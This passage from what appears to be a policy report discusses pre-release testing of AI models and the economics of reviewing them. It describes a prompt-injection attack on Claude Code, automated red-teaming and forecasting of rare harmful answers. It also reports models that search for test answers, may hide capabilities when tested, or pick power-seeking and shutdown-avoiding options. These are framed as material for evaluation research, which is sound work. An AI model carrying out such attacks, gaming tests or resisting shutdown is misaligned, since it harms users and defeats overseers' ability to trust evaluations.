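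The evidence was also useful before release. OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity work and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that its results don't show how the models perform with safeguards on, so reviewers need separate tests of the safeguarded models.

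Once strong models beat a range every time, evaluators can no longer use it to compare them. According to Shanklin's (2026) *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and had expected it to last "for a lot longer". Tests with challenges of varying difficulty remain useful for longer. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, gave models 226 challenges grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That leaves 140 challenges for measuring later models.

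### Searching without a list

In open-ended testing, people use or attack a model however they like and report whatever seems wrong. A recent case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows what such testing can add to a fixed set of tests.

Claude Code has a setting in which an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test whether this setting resisted prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which worked in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

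Rehberger set up a website that led the agent into trouble through a series of reasonable-looking steps, without any hidden harmful instructions. His result and the firm's can both be correct, because the firm measured resistance to the attacks in its scenarios and Rehberger invented a different attack.

Open-ended testing can also pick up problems that are hard to measure. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was the wrong decision. A vague warning from a few people is easy to overrule when every score looks good, so a reviewer should ask who receives such warnings and what happens next.

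Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers also use models to attack other models. One model writes requests that might produce bad behaviour, the model under test answers them, and a program or another model judges the answers. The attacking model can then write more requests like the ones that worked. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the attacks that had succeeded in earlier rounds and ran new rounds with its latest attacking models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in one set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

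A search like this produces examples of failure, but it does not show how often ordinary users will encounter them. Determined testers can find a failure so rare that no customer would ever see it, and they can also miss a common one by looking in the wrong place. Testers need a random sample to estimate how often a model fails.

### What a clean sample leaves open

If 3,000 random trials produce no failures, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. This is the 3/*n* rule from the comparison with aircraft software. When the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

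At that rate, a developer whose model handles 10 million uses a day could still have 10,000 failures a day. ChatGPT users send more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University, so ChatGPT could have 2.5 million failures a day after the same clean sample. These are upper limits, and the true numbers might be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day for the model with 10 million daily uses, the tester would need about 30 million clean trials.

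Whether a rare failure is acceptable depends on how much harm it does. Ten thousand clumsy summaries a day would be a nuisance, but ten thousand sets of usable weapon instructions would be a disaster. Random sampling is therefore a good way to check ordinary quality, but it is badly suited to ruling out rare catastrophes.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. The firm that tested Claude Code ran 720 trials, ten for each of 72 scenarios. If all 720 were independent, the results would put the failure rate for attacks of that kind below about 0.4 percent. But if runs of the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the trials provide little more evidence than 72 would, and the limit rises to about 4 percent.

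### Estimating how much use is new

A tester can also use a sample to estimate how much future use will be of kinds missing from the sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 logged conversations into kinds, and 300 of those kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation will be of an unseen kind is

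P(new kind) ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (conversations in the sample) = 300 / 10,000 = 3%

Of the 10,000 conversations in the log, 300 are each the only one of their kind. Someone who had read only the other 9,999 would not have seen that kind before. This is true of 3 percent of the log, so about 3 percent of further conversations should also be of kinds not in the log. At 10 million uses a day, that is about 300,000 conversations a day.

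Reviewers can use the same reasoning to estimate how often the model will fail in kinds of conversation they have not seen. The 300 one-off conversations are the best available guide because they were unexpected too. If the model failed in six of them, the estimate is about 2 percent. Six failures are too few for a precise figure, but they are direct evidence about uses that nobody has listed.

How much counts as new depends heavily on how finely the developer divides conversations into categories. Almost nothing will be new if "writing" is a single category, while almost everything will be if every different wording gets its own. A reviewer should therefore set the categories before seeing the count, and choose them so that conversations in the same category carry similar risks.

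### What the large usage studies found

Several companies have published studies of how people use their models. In these studies, use is concentrated in some common tasks, with a very long tail of rare ones.

In its January report *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 work tasks in a sample of conversations with Claude from November 2025. The ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of the conversations, and the most common, correcting errors in software, made up 6 percent. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own programs, the top ten tasks made up 32 percent.

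The other 76 percent of conversations are spread across nearly 3,000 other tasks, so each accounts for an average of about one conversation in 4,000. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has a nearly even chance of missing a task that rare. A developer that tests only the most popular uses will cover a useful share of conversations but miss most of the tasks.

According to UNU's summary of a 2025 study of ChatGPT, three topics accounted for nearly 80 percent of conversations: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. But ChatGPT's users may be no more alike than Claude's, because these categories are broad. "Practical guidance" covers everything from a workout plan to help with schoolwork.

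Use inside companies is also varied. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations that pay for ChatGPT. Employees most often used it for writing, communication and pulling information together, but also for planning, finance, legal work and much else.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) examined a million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website and app. The ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of these conversations, down from 24 percent three months earlier. Almost all the tasks had already appeared in an earlier sample, so people were mostly spreading out over a wider range of known tasks. This suggests that unforeseen uses arrive more slowly than the phrase "endless uses" implies.

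That conclusion calls for caution because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all had a language model match each conversation to a category in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs, according to a comparison in *Where can AI be used?* (2026). A model that has to choose from a prepared list can't record a use that is missing from it. The small number of new tasks may partly mean that few tasks on the list were left to find.

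Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because only researchers at the leading AI companies can see detailed records of conversations (*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, 2025). But a reviewer can make a Good–Turing estimate without reading private conversations. The developer would only have to supply the number of conversations, the number of kinds that appeared once, and a way to check how it sorted conversations into kinds.

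### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A sample with no failures may still contain warning signs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. A tester who asks once will probably record a success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, used this fact to predict failures before they happened. Their method works as follows:

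1. Collect a sample of requests, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each request, measure the probability that the model will give the bad answer. The researchers call this the elicitation probability.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
4. Work out how quickly the highest probability rises as the sample grows.
5. Extend that trend to the number of requests expected after release.

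The fourth step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

s = −log(−log p)

For the most dangerous requests, this score tends to fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of rarity. If one request in *n* scores above *s*, then

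log(1/n) ≈ a·s + b

where the ten highest scores determine *a* and *b*.

Suppose the worst request in 100 gets a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 gets a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts. Extending the line predicts that the worst request in 10,000 will get a bad answer about once in 180 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 50. The tester can therefore predict that some users will get a bad answer, even if the tester has never seen one.

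The researchers tested the method on 2024 versions of Claude, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had another model write up to 100,000 requests for each substance, then made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results from much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

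Across all the sample sizes tested, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst request were that close. But the average error was about a factor of 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. This matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

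Most of these trials measured the probability of one exact wording of a harmful answer, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled many answers to each request and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The average error was only about a factor of 1.5. In 75 percent of cases, the method also correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

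Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. If each of 500,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent.

The same approach worked for some behaviour that users had not tried to provoke. The researchers gave Claude 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to be a sales or medical assistant with a certain personality. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability that Claude would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. Each set of instructions represents a product that a customer might build, so the experiment comes fairly close to the problem of unlisted uses. But a model's answers to multiple-choice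 questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had sampled, and a popular model may receive billions of requests. They also assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as earlier ones.

### How the evidence can mislead

The objection that test results may not carry over to real use applies in a different way to each of these methods.

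#### Users who differ from the sample

Before release, nobody has a record of how the public uses a new model, so the developer has to rely on records from an older model or on a small trial. The users in those may not be typical.

Even a sample from the right model can be unrepresentative if it covers only a short period, because use varies with the date and the day of the week. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The share of personal conversations rose from about 35 percent on weekdays to nearly 50 percent at weekends.

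Suppose tax questions normally make up 0.5 percent of use, and a model gets 1 percent of them badly wrong. A random sample of 3,000 conversations in May would include about 15 tax questions, and the model would have an 86 percent chance of answering all of them acceptably. In April the same model would make eight times as many tax mistakes a day. A tester can reduce this problem by collecting extra examples from subjects where mistakes are serious, then weighting them by each subject's share of actual use.

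Some groups of users barely appear in the public evidence. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) was an attempt to fill one such gap, using conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Earlier studies had mostly reported worldwide totals, which didn't show how people in those countries used the system.

#### Attackers who choose their requests

A random sample of requests is a poor way to predict how a model will respond to attackers, because they choose requests to make it fail. Rehberger's attack was outside the 72 scenarios, so running them more times would not have revealed it.

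A refusal rate has the same weakness. A model that refuses 91.5 percent of the hacking requests in a test complies with about one in twelve. A criminal who finds a request that works can reuse it and share it with others, so the criminal's success rate may be far higher than one in twelve. It could also be lower if the company notices the attempts and closes the account.

Skilled people who try hard to get past the safeguards provide better evidence about unlisted uses than any random sample. A reviewer should ask how skilled they were, how long they spent and whether they had run out of ideas when they stopped. "Four experts found nothing in six weeks" is useful, even though a reviewer cannot turn it into a failure rate.

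#### Tools that arrive later

A capability evaluation measures a model with the tools that testers give it. In summer 2026 the consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that adding a cheap harness then closed the gap. A harness is a program that guides a model through a long task and connects it to other tools.

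Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but its ranking is good evidence for this conclusion. A reviewer who had cleared the other 17 models based on the first results would soon have been wrong about some of them.

This is a version of Stoica's question about tools that did not exist when a regulator certified a model. Testers cannot try a tool that nobody has built, but they can use the best harness available and record how close the model came to succeeding. A model that fails at the first step leaves a wider safety margin than one that fails at the last. AISI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol should be read with the same care, since AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

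#### Models that notice a test

A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, as Janków warned, or behave better than it would in real use. This weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, because a model can hide an ability but can't break into a network without having it. Testers still need to check how a model succeeded. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had been looking for the answers to their test.

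One partial remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Such tasks should be harder for a model to tell apart from ordinary work than puzzles written for a test would be, though a model might still recognize them as tests.

#### What testers can imagine

A stress test can fail even when testers have the right danger in mind, as one did before the 2008 crisis. From 2002, the American regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge companies that buy and guarantee home loans, used a stress test to decide how much capital each needed to survive ten years of bad conditions.

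The conditions included a fall in house prices, but it was much milder than the one that came. The regulator also never updated its formula for predicting how many borrowers would stop paying, although lenders had begun to make riskier loans. Both companies still met the requirement in the spring of 2008, and the government took them over that September.

AI testers might test for a danger badly or leave it out altogether. For example, a cyberattack test might reveal little because the test network is too easy or too hard to break into, or because the test is a year old and models and tools have since changed. OpenAI left out a danger when it had no launch test for sycophancy.

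To depend less on their own imagination, reviewers can set a goal and leave the method open. They can also group conversations by similarity instead of sorting them into a prepared list. When Anthropic did this, it found that people most often ask Claude for sleep advice at about five in the morning. An official list of job tasks has no category for this use. Someone looking at this group of conversations might think to test how the model treats people who are exhausted and alone.

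Harms that no single conversation contains are much harder to find. If a model agrees with a user a little too readily, every answer in a random sample might look acceptable, and the harm might appear only after months, in the decisions the user makes. To detect it, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who did not use the model, which is rarely possible before a release.

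## Deciding whether uncertainty calls for less review or more

Even a regulator who has read every test report will be unsure about some of what a new model will do. Some people conclude that regulators should allow its release, since they cannot weigh harms they know nothing about. Others want to delay the release until someone knows more. Economists have argued about the same choice since the 1970s, at first over forests and oil wells, and their work helps show when each conclusion is right.

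### The case for less review

An insurer knows roughly how many house fires to expect, but a regulator of general-purpose AI often doesn't know what kind of harm to expect or how common it will be. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that most AI rules are nonetheless based on risk management methods. Such rules cannot prevent a harm that nobody could have foreseen, and Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell would write rules for particular uses instead.

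Adam Thierer, who doubted that Trump's order was really voluntary, has long defended a default called permissionless innovation. It lets people try new technologies unless someone makes a strong case that they will cause serious harm, and society deals with most problems as they appear. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to stop a release, and this usually decides the matter when neither side can prove much.

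Delay also has victims, and they are hard to see. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for people who die while regulators hold back an effective treatment, as some did during the long wait for beta blockers such as propranolol. Officials can expect public blame if they approve a dangerous drug, but they rarely hear from the people a delayed drug would have saved. AIDS patients and their supporters were an exception in 1988, when over a thousand of them gathered at the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments. The same incentives could make AI reviewers too strict even if their tests were excellent.

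The essay fairly asks that any safety evaluation count the benefits that delay postpones, but those benefits are easy to overstate. When a review delays a new model by a month, the public loses a month of that model's advantage over the ones already on sale. If reviews delay every release by a month, the public stays only one month behind, unless the reviews also slow work on later models. The beta blocker delays, by contrast, lasted years, and many patients had no good alternative.

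The remaining argument is that releasing a model is how people find out what it does. In an interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), Sam Altman accepted that AI has risks that are "hard to precisely imagine" and said the only way to address them "is to ship product and learn". OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o partly supports this view, since it took public use to persuade the company to withdraw the update.

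The economist Joshua Gans has turned this into a formal argument. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, summarises his point that some harms, including misinformation, disruption to schools and job losses, are hard to assess until people use AI in earnest. If only real use can reveal such a harm, nobody learns about it by waiting, and a faster release brings both the benefits and the evidence of harm sooner.

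### The case for more review

The opposite argument begins with Arrow and Fisher (1974). *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore, when people will learn more about the consequences over time. Waiting lets them use that knowledge to decide whether to build, a choice they lose if they build now.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out a simple version with two periods, which carries over easily to AI. Suppose a developer can release a model now or wait one period, by the end of which everyone will know whether it is harmful. Let *B* be the benefit of having the model during the wait, *G* the later benefit if it is harmless, *L* the later loss if it is harmful and already out, and *p* the chance that it is harmful. If nobody can undo the release, the two choices are worth

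release now: B + (1 − p)G − pL

wait and learn: (1 − p)G

Releasing now is better only if *B* is greater than *pL*. The later benefit *G* does not affect the comparison, because a developer who waits will still get it if the model turns out to be harmless. The case for releasing the model today therefore depends on what people would lose during the wait, however beneficial the model may prove to be.

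Suppose the benefit given up by waiting, *B*, is 1, the possible loss, *L*, is 90, and its probability, *p*, is 5 percent. Waiting then gives up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 4.5. Economists call the gain from being able to learn before deciding "quasi-option value". It is never negative, but it can be too small to justify a delay. Arrow and Fisher did not think that people should avoid every irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann quote them as writing that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits" of going ahead, and that these benefits must still be weighed against the costs.

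The few attempts to measure quasi-option value give mixed results. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary factors such as the forest's value to the rest of the world. The OECD also notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance, a condition that people who call for a pause in AI sometimes forget. Somebody who believed that tests reveal nothing about a model would have no use for review, and would have to decide whether to release or ban the model based on what they already knew.

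Acting early and waiting can also both cause irreversible losses. In the OECD's discussion of climate change, a government may spend money it cannot recover if it acts early, or allow warming it cannot reverse if it waits. Similarly, if a regulator holds back a diagnostic model to study it, a patient whom the model could have helped may die in the meantime.

#### Learning in a laboratory or in the world

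In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann distinguished between cases where we can learn only by developing a site and cases where we can learn without developing it. This distinction explains much of the present argument over AI. An oil company has to drill some wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but a biologist can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without felling the trees. The case for waiting therefore holds for the forest, while the need to learn about the oil is a reason to do some drilling. Fisher and Hanemann thought most disputes about conservation were like the forest, but said only evidence could settle which kind a given case was.

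Some uncertainty about AI's harms can be resolved before release, and some only through use. AISI did not need GPT-6.2 Astra to be released to discover that the model could take over a simulated company network. But learning whether years of conversation with an agreeable chatbot make people worse at handling disagreement requires people to have those conversations. Gans and the defenders of waiting disagree partly because they have different harms in mind.

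#### Control after people come to depend on a technology

Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) described a dilemma about timing: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Early on, a society cannot tell what a technology's social effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology and made it hard to change.

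Collingridge is often cited in support of early regulation, but half of the dilemma supports the objectors, since it implies that reviewers will miss many social effects however hard they look. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to correct, so that mistakes would do less harm, rather than trying to forecast better. For an AI model, that might mean keeping the previous version running, or making sure that a hospital's staff can still do the work without the model.

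Regulation can also become entrenched. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies the option-value argument to the decision to regulate, and points out that legislatures rarely repeal rules. A government that creates a licence before it understands the technology may be stuck with a bad one. David Sacks similarly worried that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory. This is a good reason to write an expiry date into a new law. Another response, from *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing the most powerful AI, is to build governments' capacity now because nobody knows how much they will need. A trained team of testers commits a government to much less than a licensing law does, and testers take time to hire and train.

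### Sunstein on the precautionary principle

People who want caution under uncertainty often appeal to the precautionary principle. In its strong form, whoever creates a possible risk has to show that it is acceptable, and regulators should act even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them.

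Releasing Mythos widely, for example, would have risked helping criminals find flaws in hospital software. Keeping it from everyone would have left flaws that hospitals might otherwise have fixed, and criminals could have found them by other means. The strong principle would have forbidden both courses. It seems clear only when people overlook one set of risks.

In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that spending money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster makes sense, much as buying insurance does. But a sensible buyer of insurance compares the premium with the loss it covers.

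A more precise version of the principle is maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. A Lawfare article argues that maximin can justify precautionary rules for AI when a technology carries a real risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds. An abstract on The Living Library's *Knightian Uncertainty* page warns that maximin goes wrong when avoiding the worst case would impose high costs and risks of its own, or rule out very large benefits. Powerful AI models might well bring such benefits.

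Maximin also requires a list of possible outcomes. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein distinguishes Knightian uncertainty, where people can say what might happen but not how likely it is, from ignorance, where they do not even know what kinds of harm they face. A regulator who asks whether a model will help someone attack a power grid faces Knightian uncertainty. The unknown harms that worried Carpenter and Ezell fall under ignorance, so a regulator cannot apply maximin to them, because it requires comparing worst cases that nobody can yet describe.

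### A worked example

Suppose a harmless model brings society a benefit of 10, a harmful one does harm of 90, and the chance that a given model is harmful is *p*. A regulator can let the developer release the model untested, or can require a review whose expense and delay together amount to a loss of 1. The review catches 80 percent of harmful models and wrongly blocks 10 percent of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the method works with any others.

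If the developer simply releases the model, the average result is

10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

With a review, 90 percent of harmless models and 20 percent of harmful ones reach the public, so the average result is

0.9 × 10(1 − p) − 0.2 × 90p − 1 = 8 − 27p

The two are equal when *p* is 2/73, or about 2.7 percent. Above that, review is better, even though it misses one harmful model in five.

The next table shows what would happen to 1,000 models if 5 percent of them were harmful.

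| Result of the review | Harmful models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10 | 855 |
| Blocked | 40 | 95 |

The regulator has blocked 135 models, of which 95, or about 70 percent, were good products that the public never got. Blocking those lost 950 in benefits, while blocking the 40 harmful ones prevented 3,600 in harm. After subtracting 1,000 for the reviews, society is better off by 1,650, or 1.65 per model.

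The same table can account for Lyons's worry about false security. About one in 87 of the models that passed is harmful, and people may be less careful with a certified model. If this carelessness doubles the damage from each harmful model that passed, the average result with review falls from 6.65 to 5.75, still better than the 5 that society would get from releasing everything.

#### How good the review has to be

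At a 5 percent chance of harm, a review would be worth having even if it caught only 44 percent of harmful models, which is far short of Hassett's standard of "proven safe".

Review can still be a bad idea. If *p* is below about 1.4 percent, the regulator would do better to skip the review even if it were free, because the harmless models it blocked would be worth more than the harm it prevented. If *p* is above roughly 30 percent, the regulator should block every model without review, because even models that pass are too likely to be harmful.

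The argument from unlisted harms can mean two things. It may mean that half of the harmful models a regulator expects are harmful in ways that no tester would look for. Review then catches 40 percent of harmful models instead of 80, and at *p* = 5 percent it is no longer worthwhile. Or it may mean that there are other dangers in addition to the expected ones. Suppose 5 percent of models have harms that testers look for and another 5 percent have harms that no test detects. Release without review is now worth 0 on average and review 1.7, so the advantage of review is almost the same as before. Undetectable harms reach the public with or without review, so they are a poor reason to stop looking for detectable ones.

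#### When nobody knows the chance of harm

Under deep uncertainty, a regulator may be able to say only that *p* lies between 0.5 and 10 percent. One way to choose is by regret, the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice the regulator could have made knowing *p*.

| | Release | Review | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result if *p* is 0.5% | 9.5 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Average result if *p* is 10% | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
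| Largest regret | 5.3 | 1.6 | 9.5 |

A regulator who wants to avoid a large regret should choose review. The regret from reviewing by mistake is at most 1.6, compared with as much as 5.3 from releasing by mistake. Applying maximin to the averages in the table also leads to review, because the lowest average for review is 5.3, compared with 0 for the other choices.

Maximin gives a very different answer when the regulator applies it to single outcomes. The worst outcome of release is a harmful model, a loss of 90, and the worst outcome of review is a harmful model that passes, a loss of 91. A ban can do no worse than forgo a model's benefits, so its worst outcome is 0. A strict follower of maximin would therefore ban every model, however small *p* was, and rank review last. People who defend review on precautionary grounds should say which version of maximin they mean.

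These results depend on the loss that review itself causes. If that loss is 3 instead of 1, perhaps because the review takes several months longer, the break-even chance of harm rises to 5.5 percent. The largest regret becomes 3.6 for review and 3.3 for release, so a regulator using the same method would now lean slightly towards release. Opponents of an "FDA for AI" are therefore right to emphasize speed.

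#### Guessing the size of the harm

Nobody can say what a general-purpose model is worth to society or how much damage a harmful one would do, so the figures of 10 and 90 could fairly be called guesswork. But a rough idea of the damage is often enough. If the damage is 900 instead of 90, the break-even chance falls to about 0.3 percent, and if it is 9, the chance rises to about 24 percent. A regulator can tell that an attack on a power grid would do far more damage than badly written emails without knowing whether the figure is 900 or 1,100.

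### Economic models of learning about AI

The worked example treats release as a single decision. Three groups of economists have built models in which people learn about AI over time. The groups reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

#### Gans

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models AI adoption over two periods. In the main version, harm can show up only through use, and wider use makes people more likely to notice it. If they notice harm in the first period and can reverse their decision to adopt AI, they stop using it.

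With the figures from the worked example, a model released for a single period is worth having only if *p* is below 10 percent. Now add a second period that counts for 0.9 as much as the first. By then everybody knows whether the model is harmful and keeps it only if it is not, so release is worth

10 − 100p + 0.9 × 10(1 − p) = 19 − 109p

which is positive up to about 17 percent. (The general formula in Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a sign error that makes the limit slightly higher.) It can therefore make sense to release a model even when the average result in the first period is a loss, because of what people will learn.

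Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers find out about harm without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows how each kind of learning changes how fast society should adopt AI at the start, compared with a world where nobody can learn. An optimist here is someone who expects, based on what is known today, that AI will do more good than harm.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
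|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Gans thinks learning in the lab works well for drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way outside the lab, but less well when the result depends on how people respond. A trial in one school might show that AI makes homework harder to mark and discourages students, yet miss the new ways of learning that would develop once every school had it.

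The argument for speed is weaker than it looks as an argument against review, because a society in Gans's model can only adopt AI or hold back. It can't run an inexpensive test before adopting. Adding the review from the worked example to the two-period calculation gives 16.1 − 35.1*p*, which beats immediate release once *p* is above about 3.9 percent. Learning from use raises the break-even point from 2.7 percent to that level, but doesn't remove the case for testing first. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also recommends small experiments over a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

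#### Acemoglu and Lensman

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy made up of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. They assume that:

- people learn simply as time passes without a disaster, however much they use the technology
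- some sectors will be unable to switch back after a disaster
- the damage grows with the technology's capabilities

A sector should adopt the new technology when its gain this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

gain this year > μ × λ × η × (loss if stuck)

μ is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the chance each year that it arrives, if it is ever going to, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the illustration, these start at 20 percent, 5 percent and 50 percent. For the sector with the least to fear, the loss from getting stuck is about 50 times its yearly output. At the start, it should therefore adopt the technology only if doing so would gain it at least 25 percent of its output a year.

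If no disaster occurs, the estimated probability of one falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to let the safest sectors adopt the new technology first and add others at an increasing pace. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and losing the first few years of its benefits matters less if they will be enormous for a very long time. Where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

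Unregulated firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. This finding supports rules on uses more directly than licences for AI models. The policy resembles the EU's list of high-risk uses, and it requires the government to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

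They caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The most doubtful assumption for AI is that people learn at the same rate whether or not they use it. They made this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that learning from early use could justify experiments in a few sectors. They add that faster adoption might be best if rules could prevent misuse. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not a timetable for AI.

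#### Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles

Guerreiro and colleagues come closest to modelling the review of a single product. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or start with a beta test on a limited group of users. The larger the group, the more likely the test is to reveal something. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator about the risks and bears only a small share of any harm to the public.

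The best policy in their model has two stages. If the expected harm to the public is smaller than the benefit to users, the regulator lets the developer release the system at once. Otherwise, the regulator allows only a beta test of limited size and uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or order its withdrawal. They point to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos as a real example of such a test, although Anthropic chose to run the test and no regulator set the limits.

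They also explain why making developers pay for harm would not be enough. An optimistic developer expects few claims and releases too much. A tax set in advance could correct for this only if the government knew how optimistic each developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Bankruptcy makes the problem worse, since a company cannot pay for damage worth more than it owns. Gans is more favourable to liability, finding in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that it often works better than restrictions imposed in advance, but that paper does not include this disagreement about risk.

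The result of Guerreiro and colleagues depends heavily on whose beliefs count. They judge every policy by the regulator's view of the risks and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If regulators are too cautious, as critics say the FDA is, a policy that seems ideal to them will block good products. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2023, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo reached a different conclusion. They found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, but that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the ideal. A legislator should be wary of basing a law on either version alone.

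In the version of the model where nobody can reverse a release, the regulator should skip the beta test, approve systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms, and forbid the rest. The apparent conflict with Arrow and Fisher arises because the two concern different kinds of test. A beta test exposes real people to the system, so it can itself cause lasting harm, and in this version of the model its results come too late to be useful. A capability evaluation on a sealed network can produce results before anyone outside is at risk.

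### Which facts decide the matter

Review is much more valuable when a release cannot be reversed. Suppose the developer in the worked example could spot a harmful model early and withdraw it after a tenth of the damage. The break-even chance of harm would rise from 2.7 percent to about 24 percent, and review would seldom be worthwhile. OpenAI could withdraw its update to GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers, but a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

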